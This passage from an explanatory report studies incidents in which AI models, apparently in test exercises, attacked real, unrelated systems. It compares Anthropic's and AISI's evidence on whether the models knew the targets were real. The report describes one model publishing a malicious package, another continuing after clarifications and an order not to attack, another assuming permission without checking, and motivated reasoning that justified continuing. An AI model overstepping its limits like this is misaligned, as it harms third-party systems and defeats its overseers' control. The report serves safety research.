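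This is direct evidence that training can change the behaviour, because both versions came from the same starting point. But the scores come from simulated tests, with 60 runs for each version. Practice on impossible tasks might teach a model to recognise that kind of test as well as to respect limits, so the experiment doesn't rule out AISI's explanation. The disagreement continued in the two assessments published in October, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI had exchanged findings while they worked, so their conclusions aren't fully independent where they agree.

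Giving newer models the real transcripts avoids some of these problems. Anthropic had each model choose the next turn at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in 85% and Opus 5 in 100%. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model had begun to approach unrelated systems. The test is narrow because it covers only a single turn after another model's actions, and the newer models may have recognised that they hadn't written the earlier steps.

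### Ignorance or indifference

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic took this to mean they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

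For Mythos 5, part of the new evidence came from showing each tool output to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The difference shows that the surrounding history strongly affected how the model interpreted the same text. The 79% doesn't measure accuracy, because a copy might also mistake a good imitation for a real system.

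The answers to questions asked at different points in the transcript were also evidence against a simple mistake. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. As the edited continuations showed, hints that the environment was real changed what the model said far more than what it did.

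Ignorance still played some part, because bluntly telling the model that the host was live did stop the original plan. AISI's result seems to conflict with this, since its version of the model continued despite 16 clarifications and sometimes despite an order not to attack. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that the model read before up to 50 turns of new work. Anthropic's reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns. AISI's model had also acted against the maintainer before the restart, whereas Anthropic's hadn't yet published anything.

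AISI's findings are therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 could have the relevant facts and fail to act on them, but weaker evidence that it weighed the harm and didn't care. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. One argument was based on the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was based on the clock showing 2026, though that was the correct year.

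The other models need different explanations. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed, without checking, that it had permission, so telling it the target was real didn't help. The research model misjudged its surroundings in a way that suited its task, but it readily gave up when it had a way out. For the early version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic has only the transcript and the model's answers to questions. These show that the model hardly considered whether its targets were unrelated to the exercise, but they don't show whether a working abort command would have prevented the attack.
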